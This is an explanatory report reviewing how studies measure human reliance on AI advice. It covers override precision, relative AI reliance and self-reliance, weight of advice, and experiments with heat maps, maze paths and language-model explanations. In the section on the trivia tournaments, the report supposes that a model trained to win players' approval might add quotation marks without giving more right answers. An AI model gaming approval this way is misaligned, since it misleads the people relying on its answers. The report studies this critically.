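Precision also does not count the errors that people let through. If 20 of 100 AI diagnoses are wrong, a clinician who overrides only one diagnosis, correctly, has a precision of 100 percent but has missed 19 errors.

### Factory workers and radiologists

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heat maps on experts doing realistic inspection work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In the United States, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a model's score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a problem. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas.

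The study reports how often people overruled right and wrong predictions. The model's detection rates and the numbers of images imply that it was wrong on 5 of the 200 circuit boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays, so it is possible to work out approximate figures for override precision and plain accuracy too:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
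| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right predictions overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Override precision | 25% | 64% | 19% | 24% |
| Final answers right | 93% | 99% | 71% | 79% |
| Model's answers right | 97.5% | 97.5% | 90% | 90% |

The factory workers who saw heat maps overruled more of the model's wrong predictions and fewer of its right ones than those who did not, and they took no longer over each image. Perhaps the heat maps helped because a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. The workers without heat maps caught 86 percent of the model's errors, yet only about a quarter of their overrides were correct, because the model made so few errors.

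The radiologists' results look more like the invented example. With heat maps, their accuracy and override precision rose, but the share of wrong predictions they overruled fell from 57.7 to 50.8 percent. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains in both experiments to experts with heat maps following more right predictions and overruling more wrong ones, but the radiologists did only the first. The drop may be chance, because the study reports no significance test for it and every radiologist saw the same five wrong predictions.

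The radiologists would have classified more X-rays correctly by accepting every prediction, but they would have missed more lesions. The model found only 5 of the 7 X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists found 6.3 on average, with or without heat maps. The radiologists also wrongly flagged more of the 43 healthy X-rays, about 14 without heat maps and about 10 with them, compared with 3 for the model. For each extra lesion they found, they raised about eight extra false alarms without heat maps and about five with them. Precision counts a missed lesion and a false alarm equally, but missing a lesion is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so an override precision of 24 percent could be quite acceptable here.

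### Who changed their mind

Neither experiment recorded the radiologists' answers before they saw the model's, so it is unclear how often radiologists abandoned a correct reading because of the model. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that address this question in experiments where people answer both before and after seeing the advice.

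*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer.

Like Guo and colleagues' reliance level, both measures leave out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person abandons an answer that the advice matched.

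For the invented example, the measures so far come out as follows:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% |
| Override precision | 9/20 = 45% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the first answer and advice differ | 20/34 = 59% | 22/34 = 65% |
| RAIR | 11/22 = 50% | 17/22 = 77% |
| RSR | 9/12 = 75% | 5/12 = 42% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 9/20 = 45% | 5/20 = 25% |

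Accuracy on disagreements is one of the measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). A developer could quote it, along with override precision, final accuracy and RAIR, to argue that the heat maps help, while a critic could quote the last two rows to argue that they harm. All the figures are correct, but a study that reports only one can mislead unintentionally.

RAIR and RSR are most useful together. Subtracting RSR from 100 percent gives the share of these cases in which people switched from a right answer to the wrong advice, if no one moved to a third answer. Someone who switched at random would switch equally often to right and wrong advice, so their RAIR and RSR would add to 100 percent. In the invented example, people without heat maps switch to right advice 50 percent of the time and to wrong advice 25 percent of the time, a gap of 25 points. With heat maps,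 the figures are 77 and 58 percent, a gap of 19 points, which fits the small drop in d′.

The same check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was right on half. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it most. These explanations raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a borderline significant increase (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which was not a significant change.

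Without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time. They hardly distinguished the two and mostly kept their first answers, yet Schemmer and colleagues take this group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

With explanations, the gap grew from about 1.5 points to about 8. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have relied on the AI more in all cases, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. They may be right, but each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 7-point change in the gap could easily be due to chance. The figures for individuals are even less precise, because with 16 reviews and first answers right about 55 percent of the time, a typical participant would have had only about four cases for each measure.

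Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate only when a person with AI advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Their participants didn't meet this standard, with or without explanations.

A trade-off between the two measures also appears with real explanations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features, but a lower RSR with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise, as the first difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 32.9 percent and the second from 1.0 to 24.6 percent.

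### Three views of the same decision

Researchers who say they measure appropriate reliance often measure different things. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance among them. Ten experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the dominance view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues.

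The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The last column shows how many films in the invented example fall into each, without and with heat maps.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8, 8 |
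| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0, 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 11, 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 11, 17 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3, 7 |
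| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9, 5 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0, 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 58, 58 |

The traditional view doesn't use the person's first answer, so it also works for one-step procedures. It counts every right final answer as appropriate reliance, so the total equals accuracy (78 and 80). This credits the model with 58 films that people had already got right. It also counts as over-reliance the 8 films where the person and the model made the same mistake, although the model only confirmed what the person thought. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone into an error and one that fails to correct a person who couldn't have solved the case alone.

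A combined score can also hide which kind of case improved. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent).

The appropriateness view covers only the cases where the advice could change a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, which is 34 of the 100 films in the invented example. It leaves out 8 of the model's 20 errors, where the person's first answer was also wrong. If a better heat map led people to see that they and the model were both wrong, RAIR and RSR would not change. With more than two possible answers, the two measures also leave out cases where the person and the model make different mistakes, such as when the clinician first says heart failure, the model says pneumonia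 and the patient has a tumour.

In the dominance view, reliance is judged by whether the technology's influence helps or harms the person's decisions, and all eight combinations have names. In the invented example, advice without heat maps leads people to correct 11 wrong first answers and abandon 3 right ones, for a net gain of 8. With heat maps, they correct 17 and abandon 7, for a net gain of 10. The heat maps therefore increase both the benefit and the harm. A person who reached the right answer when both their first answer and the advice were wrong would also get credit. The labels are confusing, though. Switching to right advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", and starting and staying right counts as "beneficial reliance", even if the advice made no difference.

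"Over-reliance" can refer to three different numbers. In the group without heat maps, people end up wrong on 11 of the 20 films where the model's advice is wrong, or 55 percent. They give up 3 of the 12 right answers that the model contradicts, or 25 percent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 3 by all 34 disagreements, which gives 9 percent. Comparing over-reliance across studies therefore requires knowing what each study divided by.

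### Partial overrides

Many recommendations are numbers, such as prices, risks or grades, and people often settle on a value between the recommendation and their own estimate. If any departure from the recommendation counted as an override, entering 59 after the model recommended 60 would count the same as entering 10.

The usual measure for numerical advice in a two-step procedure is the *weight of advice*:

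Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant's suitability at 80, sees an algorithm's score of 40 and settles on 60. The weight on the algorithm's advice is (60 − 80) ÷ (40 − 80), or 0.5, because the recruiter moved halfway to its score. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1.

The formula has no value when the advice equals the first answer, and it behaves erratically when the two are close. A recruiter who starts at 60, sees 62 and settles on 65 gets a weight of 2.5. Negative weights are possible too, because people sometimes move away from the advice. Someone who starts at 60, sees 50 and settles on 65 gets −0.5. Some versions of the formula use absolute values, which would turn this into 0.5 and make the person look half persuaded. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix uses absolute values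 and also prints the fraction upside down.)

Like the override rate, the weight of advice doesn't show whether the person should have followed the advice. The researcher can calculate the ideal weight by replacing the final answer with the true value. If the applicant's true suitability is 80, the recruiter should have given the algorithm's score no weight. If it is 60, a weight of 0.5 was right.

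When participants give no answer before seeing the advice, researchers can measure how far the final answer is from the advice and from the truth. Hunsicker and colleagues measured the distance from the advice in their hiring experiment. They based the applicants' true suitability on ratings by six graduate students in psychology. The algorithm's three wrong scores were 20, 30 and 20, where the true values were 60, 70 and 60.

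Participants' ratings were 14.7 points from the accurate scores on average, and 26.9 points from the wrong ones. So people did correct the wrong scores, but probably not fully, because a rating 26.9 points from a score that is 40 points off must be at least 13.1 points from the truth. They also adjusted the accurate scores by about 15 points, when accepting them would have left no error.

The explanations were bar charts of how five qualifications had affected the score. For the wrong scores, the researchers also distorted the charts so that a careful reader could find the mistake. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English skills lowering the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Even so, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores (p = 0.003).

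People who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores, but the effect was fairly small. The correlation between seeing the charts and distance from the wrong scores was −0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation. After allowing for other factors, explanations accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in distance across all ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They had predicted the opposite, that explanations would make wrong scores stand out.

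After each rating, participants said how expected the algorithm's score was. They found wrong scores more unexpected than accurate ones, which accounted for 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which their ratings were further from wrong scores than from accurate ones. People with charts found the wrong scores about as unexpected as people without charts did, but their ratings stayed closer to those scores. The charts may therefore have made people more willing to defer to a surprising score, rather than less likely to notice that it was odd. But because participants didn't rate the CVs before seeing the scores, we can't tell whether the charts pulled them away from a view they had already formed or changed how they read the CVs.

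## How explanations change the three measures

Explanations in the form of heat maps helped factory workers overrule more of a model's wrong predictions, but bar charts kept people in a hiring experiment closer to an algorithm's wrong scores. There are at least three possible outcomes when people are given an explanation, each with a different pattern of response times, error detection and overrides. The explanation can make advice easier to check. It can make the model look competent, so that people accept more of its advice, right or wrong. It can also go unread. The table shows the pattern to expect in each case, compared with advice alone and excluding time spent reading the explanation.

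| | Advice is cheaper to check | Model looks more competent | Explanation goes unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time on wrong advice | Grows, because a failed check leads to more work | Shrinks | No change |
| Wrong advice rejected (hit rate) | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Right advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | Falls or stays the same | Falls | No change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Rises | No change | No change |
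| Wrong first answers corrected (RAIR) | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Right first answers kept (RSR) | Rises | Falls | No change |

Better checking and greater persuasion both raise RAIR, but better checking also raises the hit rate and RSR, while persuasion lowers them. Researchers can therefore use the hit rate and RSR, but not RAIR, to tell the two apart. Real explanations often have more than one of these effects at once, so experimental results are rarely this clear.

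### Making advice cheaper to check

Accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort, while checking it can take a lot. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when checking it is much easier than solving the problem. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was not much easier. For example, checking a written argument for an answer in a reading test takes about as much effort as answering the question.

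In five experiments, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted paths clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. In the smallest, people could solve the maze about as easily as check the path. The paths may also have helped in medium mazes, but the result is uncertain. The estimated reduction there was 0.92 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to 2.08, compared with an estimate of 1.74 in the largest mazes.

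Another 170 people got the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighting, but people had to map them onto the maze. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In an exploratory follow-up, 15 people saw a version in which the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted no wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared this group with groups from the earlier experiments, so this result is less certain than the others.

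People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned them more money. In the fourth experiment, which tested this, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The fifth experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits, worth ten cents, working with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to see its path too. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one.

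These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make errors easy to find. But the researchers built the explanations so that every error was visible. A heat map on an X-ray shows nothing as clear as a line through a wall. It can show that the model relied on a cloudy patch, but the clinician still has to judge whether the patch is pneumonia.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader has to read on to confirm this, because the review may end by condemning the film. Both explanations are highlighted text,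 so the format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps.

Explanations that describe the model's reasoning but don't let people verify the answer can cause two problems. They may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to spot, or a bad reason for a right answer, which tempts people to reject it. Even someone who doesn't reject the right answer has to solve the problem from scratch to check it, so the explanation saves no effort.

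Even a poor model can be useful to someone who can always tell when it is right. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, such a person is right 80 percent of the time alone and works with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time on a task with 1,000 possible answers. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 percent. A person who is right only half the time alone would reach 55 percent. Both detect every error, but 80 percent of the first person's overrides are correct, compared with 50 percent of the second's. An explanation that exposes an error doesn't necessarily help the person find the right answer.

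To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 sets of results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, and people working with the AI did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In 21, the explanations didn't allow verification and there was no complementary performance. In the other three, people achieved complementary performance without verification, but they also achieved it when given only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

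The perfect match calls for some caution because the same two researchers judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. The classification of the results is also open to dispute. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote, had listed one of the five successes, an experiment with trivia players, among studies without complementary performance.

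Later experiments by Senoner and colleagues fit the theory fairly well. Heat maps helped factory workers catch errors on circuit boards, where a highlighted spot is easy to check, but they did not help radiologists, because a highlighted area of a lung is harder to judge.

### Making the model look competent

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of them and found that the AI alone would have done better than people working with its help. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

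When the AI is 36 percentage points more accurate than people, as it is here, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their score. This is because the share of cases where only the AI is right is 36 points larger than the share where only the person is right. If an explanation persuaded people to adopt the AI's answer in a random tenth of the disagreements, their score would rise by 3.6 points without their getting any better at judging the advice.

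Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. If explanations lead people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, people gain about as many right answers as they lose. Their average score barely changes, and the effect appears only when researchers analyze right and wrong advice separately.

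"Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" (Bansal et al., 2021) reports experiments with 1,626 participants, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone in every condition, but adding explanations to the confidence score brought no significant improvement. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

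That pattern fits persuasion, but Guo and colleagues later found that on the law-school questions, people lost more by misjudging when to follow the AI than by following it too often.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make the explanations less persuasive. In a pilot with three groups of 50 people, one group saw highlighting for both possible answers, so a negative ending to a review stood out as well as its positive opening. This reduced the extra acceptance of wrong answers, but people did slightly worse overall than those who saw highlighting only for the AI's answer. In the main experiments, some people saw explanations of both answers only when the AI was unsure. This did not significantly improve their accuracy either.

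Over-reliance can be common even without explanations. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice but no explanation of a model's reasoning. The advice was wrong in two cases, and about 28 percent of radiologists and 42 percent of physicians in internal and emergency medicine gave a wrong diagnosis in both. The advice affected their diagnoses about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist.

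In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from such errors. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI advice the clinicians received came from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which gave attentive clinicians a reason to reject the advice.

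Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without a model. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary advice raised it by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The heat maps didn't clearly make the biased models more persuasive, so this experiment is weak evidence that people take explanations as a sign of a model's competence. It is better evidence that people can overlook an explanation that exposes an error, or see it and not know how to interpret it.

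In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the beliefs behind persuasion. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Their model was right on 98 percent of test cases, so they altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time in the experiment. About half the participants saw how features of the car had affected the model's answer. Everyone answered once before the model's advice and again after it.

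People who rated the AI as more transparent switched to its answer more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects were almost equal (0.174 and 0.173). They also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people who gave higher ratings on either measure tended to switch to wrong advice more often. Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise the advice but also leads them to trust the AI too much.

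The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not people's opinions of the AI, which they asked about only after the 12 decisions. Someone who had often followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it was clear and competent. The explanations had a correlation of 0.04 with switching to right advice and 0.11 with switching to wrong advice. With 200 people, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

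### Getting people to read the explanation

An explanation can't help or persuade anyone who doesn't look at it. In Spillner and colleagues' study of explanation formats, people spent less than five seconds on nearly half of their final decisions. Some designers therefore use *cognitive forcing*, changing the procedure so that people have to think before they accept advice.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away.

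Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people accept correct advice less often. In signal-detection terms, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rose, so part of the effect was a general increase in caution. Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a developer choosing by satisfaction ratings would probably have rejected the effective designs.

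Forcing takes extra time on every case but can help only when the advice is wrong. Suppose a clinician has to wait 30 seconds before seeing each of 40 diagnoses, which adds 20 minutes in total. If 8 of the diagnoses are wrong, the clinician waits at least two and a half minutes for each error caught. With a better model that makes only 2 errors, the wait is at least ten minutes for each. Fok and Weld also list mental effort and lower satisfaction as drawbacks, and suggest that explanations people can verify quickly would make forcing less burdensome.

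Later evidence on forcing is mixed. In a 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people accepted wrong advice more often when asked for a first answer. One possible reason is that more attention helps only if people can find something useful in the explanation. In the group's earlier study, people with no AI experience who saw a written explanation took longer, but switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. If an explanation persuades people without letting them check anything, making them read it could increase over-reliance.

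### Written reasons from language models

Language models make this problem more urgent because they can write a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

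The same response can contain a part that persuades people and a part that helps them check it. Readers can look up a cited source or notice a contradiction. But contradictions help readers only if models produce them, and a better model may make fewer errors overall while leaving fewer clues to the remaining errors.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use written explanations in competition. The researchers ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on a first answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions.

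The teams' first answers were correct 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Someone who picked a correct agent whenever either of the two was correct would have scored 77.6 percent, so the players were adding their own knowledge. They also got better at choosing between the agents over the rounds.

Gor and colleagues report that teams whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time. That figure includes 604 cases in which at least one agent agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to change it. In the 62 cases where neither agent agreed with the team, teams switched to a wrong answer 12.9 percent of the time. The second figure is closer to this report's definition of RSR and implies an RSR of about 87 percent.

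Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Being able to check the explanation may have helped them, but Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause and effect. The agents wrote their own explanations, and nobody assigned the clues at random. An agent that could cite a clue may also have given a better answer, or one that the players already half remembered.

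Teams also seem to have based few decisions directly on explanations. One of the researchers watched recordings of the tournaments and noted why teams changed their answers. When a right answer was available, agreement between the two agents accounted for 55 percent of revised answers and the players' own knowledge for 34 percent. Explanations accounted for 4.4 percent, or about 30 decisions. Teams got roughly 25 of those right, which is encouraging, but the sample is small to base a design on.

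The researchers also compared the features of the explanations players chose with the features that predicted right answers. Players favoured explanations with quotation marks and with wording similar to the question, but these were only weak signs that the answer was right. The language model GPT-4o rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, and these ratings were better signs. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked near the top both for players' preferences and for predicting right answers. Quotation marks are easy for a model to add, so training a model to win players' approval might produce more quotations without more right answers.

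A language model can show where it is unsure instead of giving a reason. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the words where the model was least certain. Participants could also follow links or search the web before deciding.

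The shaded words increased agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent, though a developer might expect them to make people more careful. Agreement rose by about six points both when the model was right (from 82.7 to 88.6 percent) and when it was wrong (from 51.7 to 57.3 percent). The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give a small change in d′, from 0.90 to 1.02, and a larger one in c, from 0.49 to 0.69. So the shading mainly made people more willing to accept the answer. Perhaps the unshaded words looked certain by comparison, but the experiment didn't test that.

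Scores for each step led people to check the answers less. Those who saw the scores followed links in 32 percent of cases and searched the web in 25 percent, compared with 56 percent and 34 percent for people without uncertainty information. But the people who saw scores searched in 34 percent of cases when the model was wrong and only 16 percent when it was right, so most of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary.

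Even so, none of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 percent. Average decision times did not differ significantly either, so a researcher who measured only time and accuracy would have missed the change in checking. The questions were hard for lay people, and searching didn't always help. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

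### What the average effect hides

Pooled results give little evidence that explanations generally improve decisions. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that people did no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 effects from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Including explanations made no significant difference.

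These averages give good reason not to assume that a new explanation will help, but they don't show that explanations have no effect. Most of the experiments measured overall performance, which persuasion raises when the model is strong and lowers when it is weak. Bansal and colleagues found almost no change in average accuracy, even though explanations had opposite effects on accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The average can also hide a few explanations that work well, such as those in the factory and the largest mazes, among many that don't.

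Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of 49 researchers, go further and argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should stop trying to build people's trust in complex models by explaining outputs after the fact. They don't object to models simple enough for experts to understand directly, and they accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults.

Part of their argument is that such an explanation is a poor basis for trust. It usually comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first, or from estimates of how much each input mattered. If the approximation were complete and exact, people could understand the original model through it, and the original would no longer be opaque. So an explanation of an opaque model must either differ from what the model does or match it to an unknown degree.

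This shows that the explanations are incomplete, but they can still be useful. A heat map that correctly shows a model relying on a metal marker gives a clinician a reason to doubt the diagnosis, even if the map leaves out everything else the model did. Fok and Weld go further, arguing that for a single decision, an explanation's accuracy about the model matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. For example, the encyclopaedia sentence confirms Einstein's birthplace even if the model found the answer some other way.

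An accurate explanation isn't enough to calibrate trust either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the exact weights of a simple pricing model corrected its mistakes less than people who couldn't see them.

The strongest results in favour of explanations come from tasks where people could check what they were shown. The maze experiments show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, but they used ideal explanations of a simulated AI, which is very different from the complex models Afroogh and colleagues have in mind. The factory experiment is stronger evidence against their position, because experienced workers caught more errors with heat maps on realistic inspection images. Dutta and colleagues' results on diagnosing anomalies also favour explanations, though less clearly.

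Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system on that basis. A hospital could use such testing to judge how far to trust a model on average, probably more reliably than it could with any heat map, but a clinician couldn't use it to decide which diagnoses to doubt.

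## Whether the measures show comprehension

A clinician can seem to understand a model, accepting its right diagnoses and rejecting its wrong ones, without knowing how it works. People who do understand how a model works can still make bad decisions when using it.

### Good decisions without understanding

The simplest way to catch a model's errors without understanding the model is to know the task. A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung will reject the software's diagnosis of "healthy" without knowing anything about how the software works.

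Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to remove this advantage by using questions that participants could follow but probably couldn't solve. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some form of explanation. The published accuracy figures imply these rates:

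| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 0.58 |

People who saw only the answers could hardly tell right from wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's judgement, because the full reasoning made people more likely to accept answers in general. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones, so d′, which measures how well people told them apart, was about as high as with the arguments for and against. With only about 100 judgements of each kind per group, the differences in d′ could easily be due to chance.

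People can also reject wrong advice by distrusting everything. Palod and colleagues also calculate *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and note that someone who rejects every answer would do best on it. The false-alarm rate reveals this strategy because people who use it also reject the correct answers.

People may also react to surprise, as they partly did to the wrong scores in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment. But surprise depends on what the person already expects, so it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis that looks ordinary.

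### Understanding without good decisions

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a chest X-ray shows the metal marker from a hospital's portable scanner. Staff use that scanner for the sickest patients, so the model is right on most X-rays. A clinician who knows this understands the model completely, but may still accept its wrong diagnoses.

One possible reason is haste, since the clinician may not check the corner of each film at the end of a long shift. Haste is hard to confirm from response times, because the fastest decisions in one experiment by Spillner and colleagues were no less accurate than the slowest.

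Fear of blame can also keep clinicians from overriding the model. If the hospital demands a written justification for every override but none for accepting the advice, a clinician who doubts a diagnosis may sign it anyway. Another clinician may see that the diagnosis rests on the marker but be unable to tell from the film whether the patient has pneumonia. All of these clinicians would have a low hit rate, though none of them needs a better explanation of the model.

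### Asking people to predict the model

Researchers can test comprehension more directly by asking about the model instead of the patient. The marker model gives a short example of each of the main tests:

- In *forward simulation*, the person predicts the model's output on a new case. The film shows healthy lungs and a marker. Someone who understands the model predicts "pneumonia", while someone who only reads the film predicts "no pneumonia".
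- In *counterfactual simulation*, the person works out how a change to the case would affect the output. The film shows a cloudy lung and a marker, and the model's diagnosis is pneumonia. Someone who understands the model knows that covering the marker would reverse the diagnosis and that erasing the cloudy patch would not.
- In failure prediction, the person picks out the films that the model will get wrong. Someone who understands the model picks healthy lungs with a marker and pneumonia without one.

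The choice of cases strongly affects whether predicting a model's output shows comprehension. If a model is right on 90 percent of films, a radiologist who ignores it and reads every film correctly will still predict its output 90 percent of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore used cases on which the model was right only half the time, so that this strategy would score 50 percent. They also tested people on different cases from those explained to them, because some explanations reveal the model's output.

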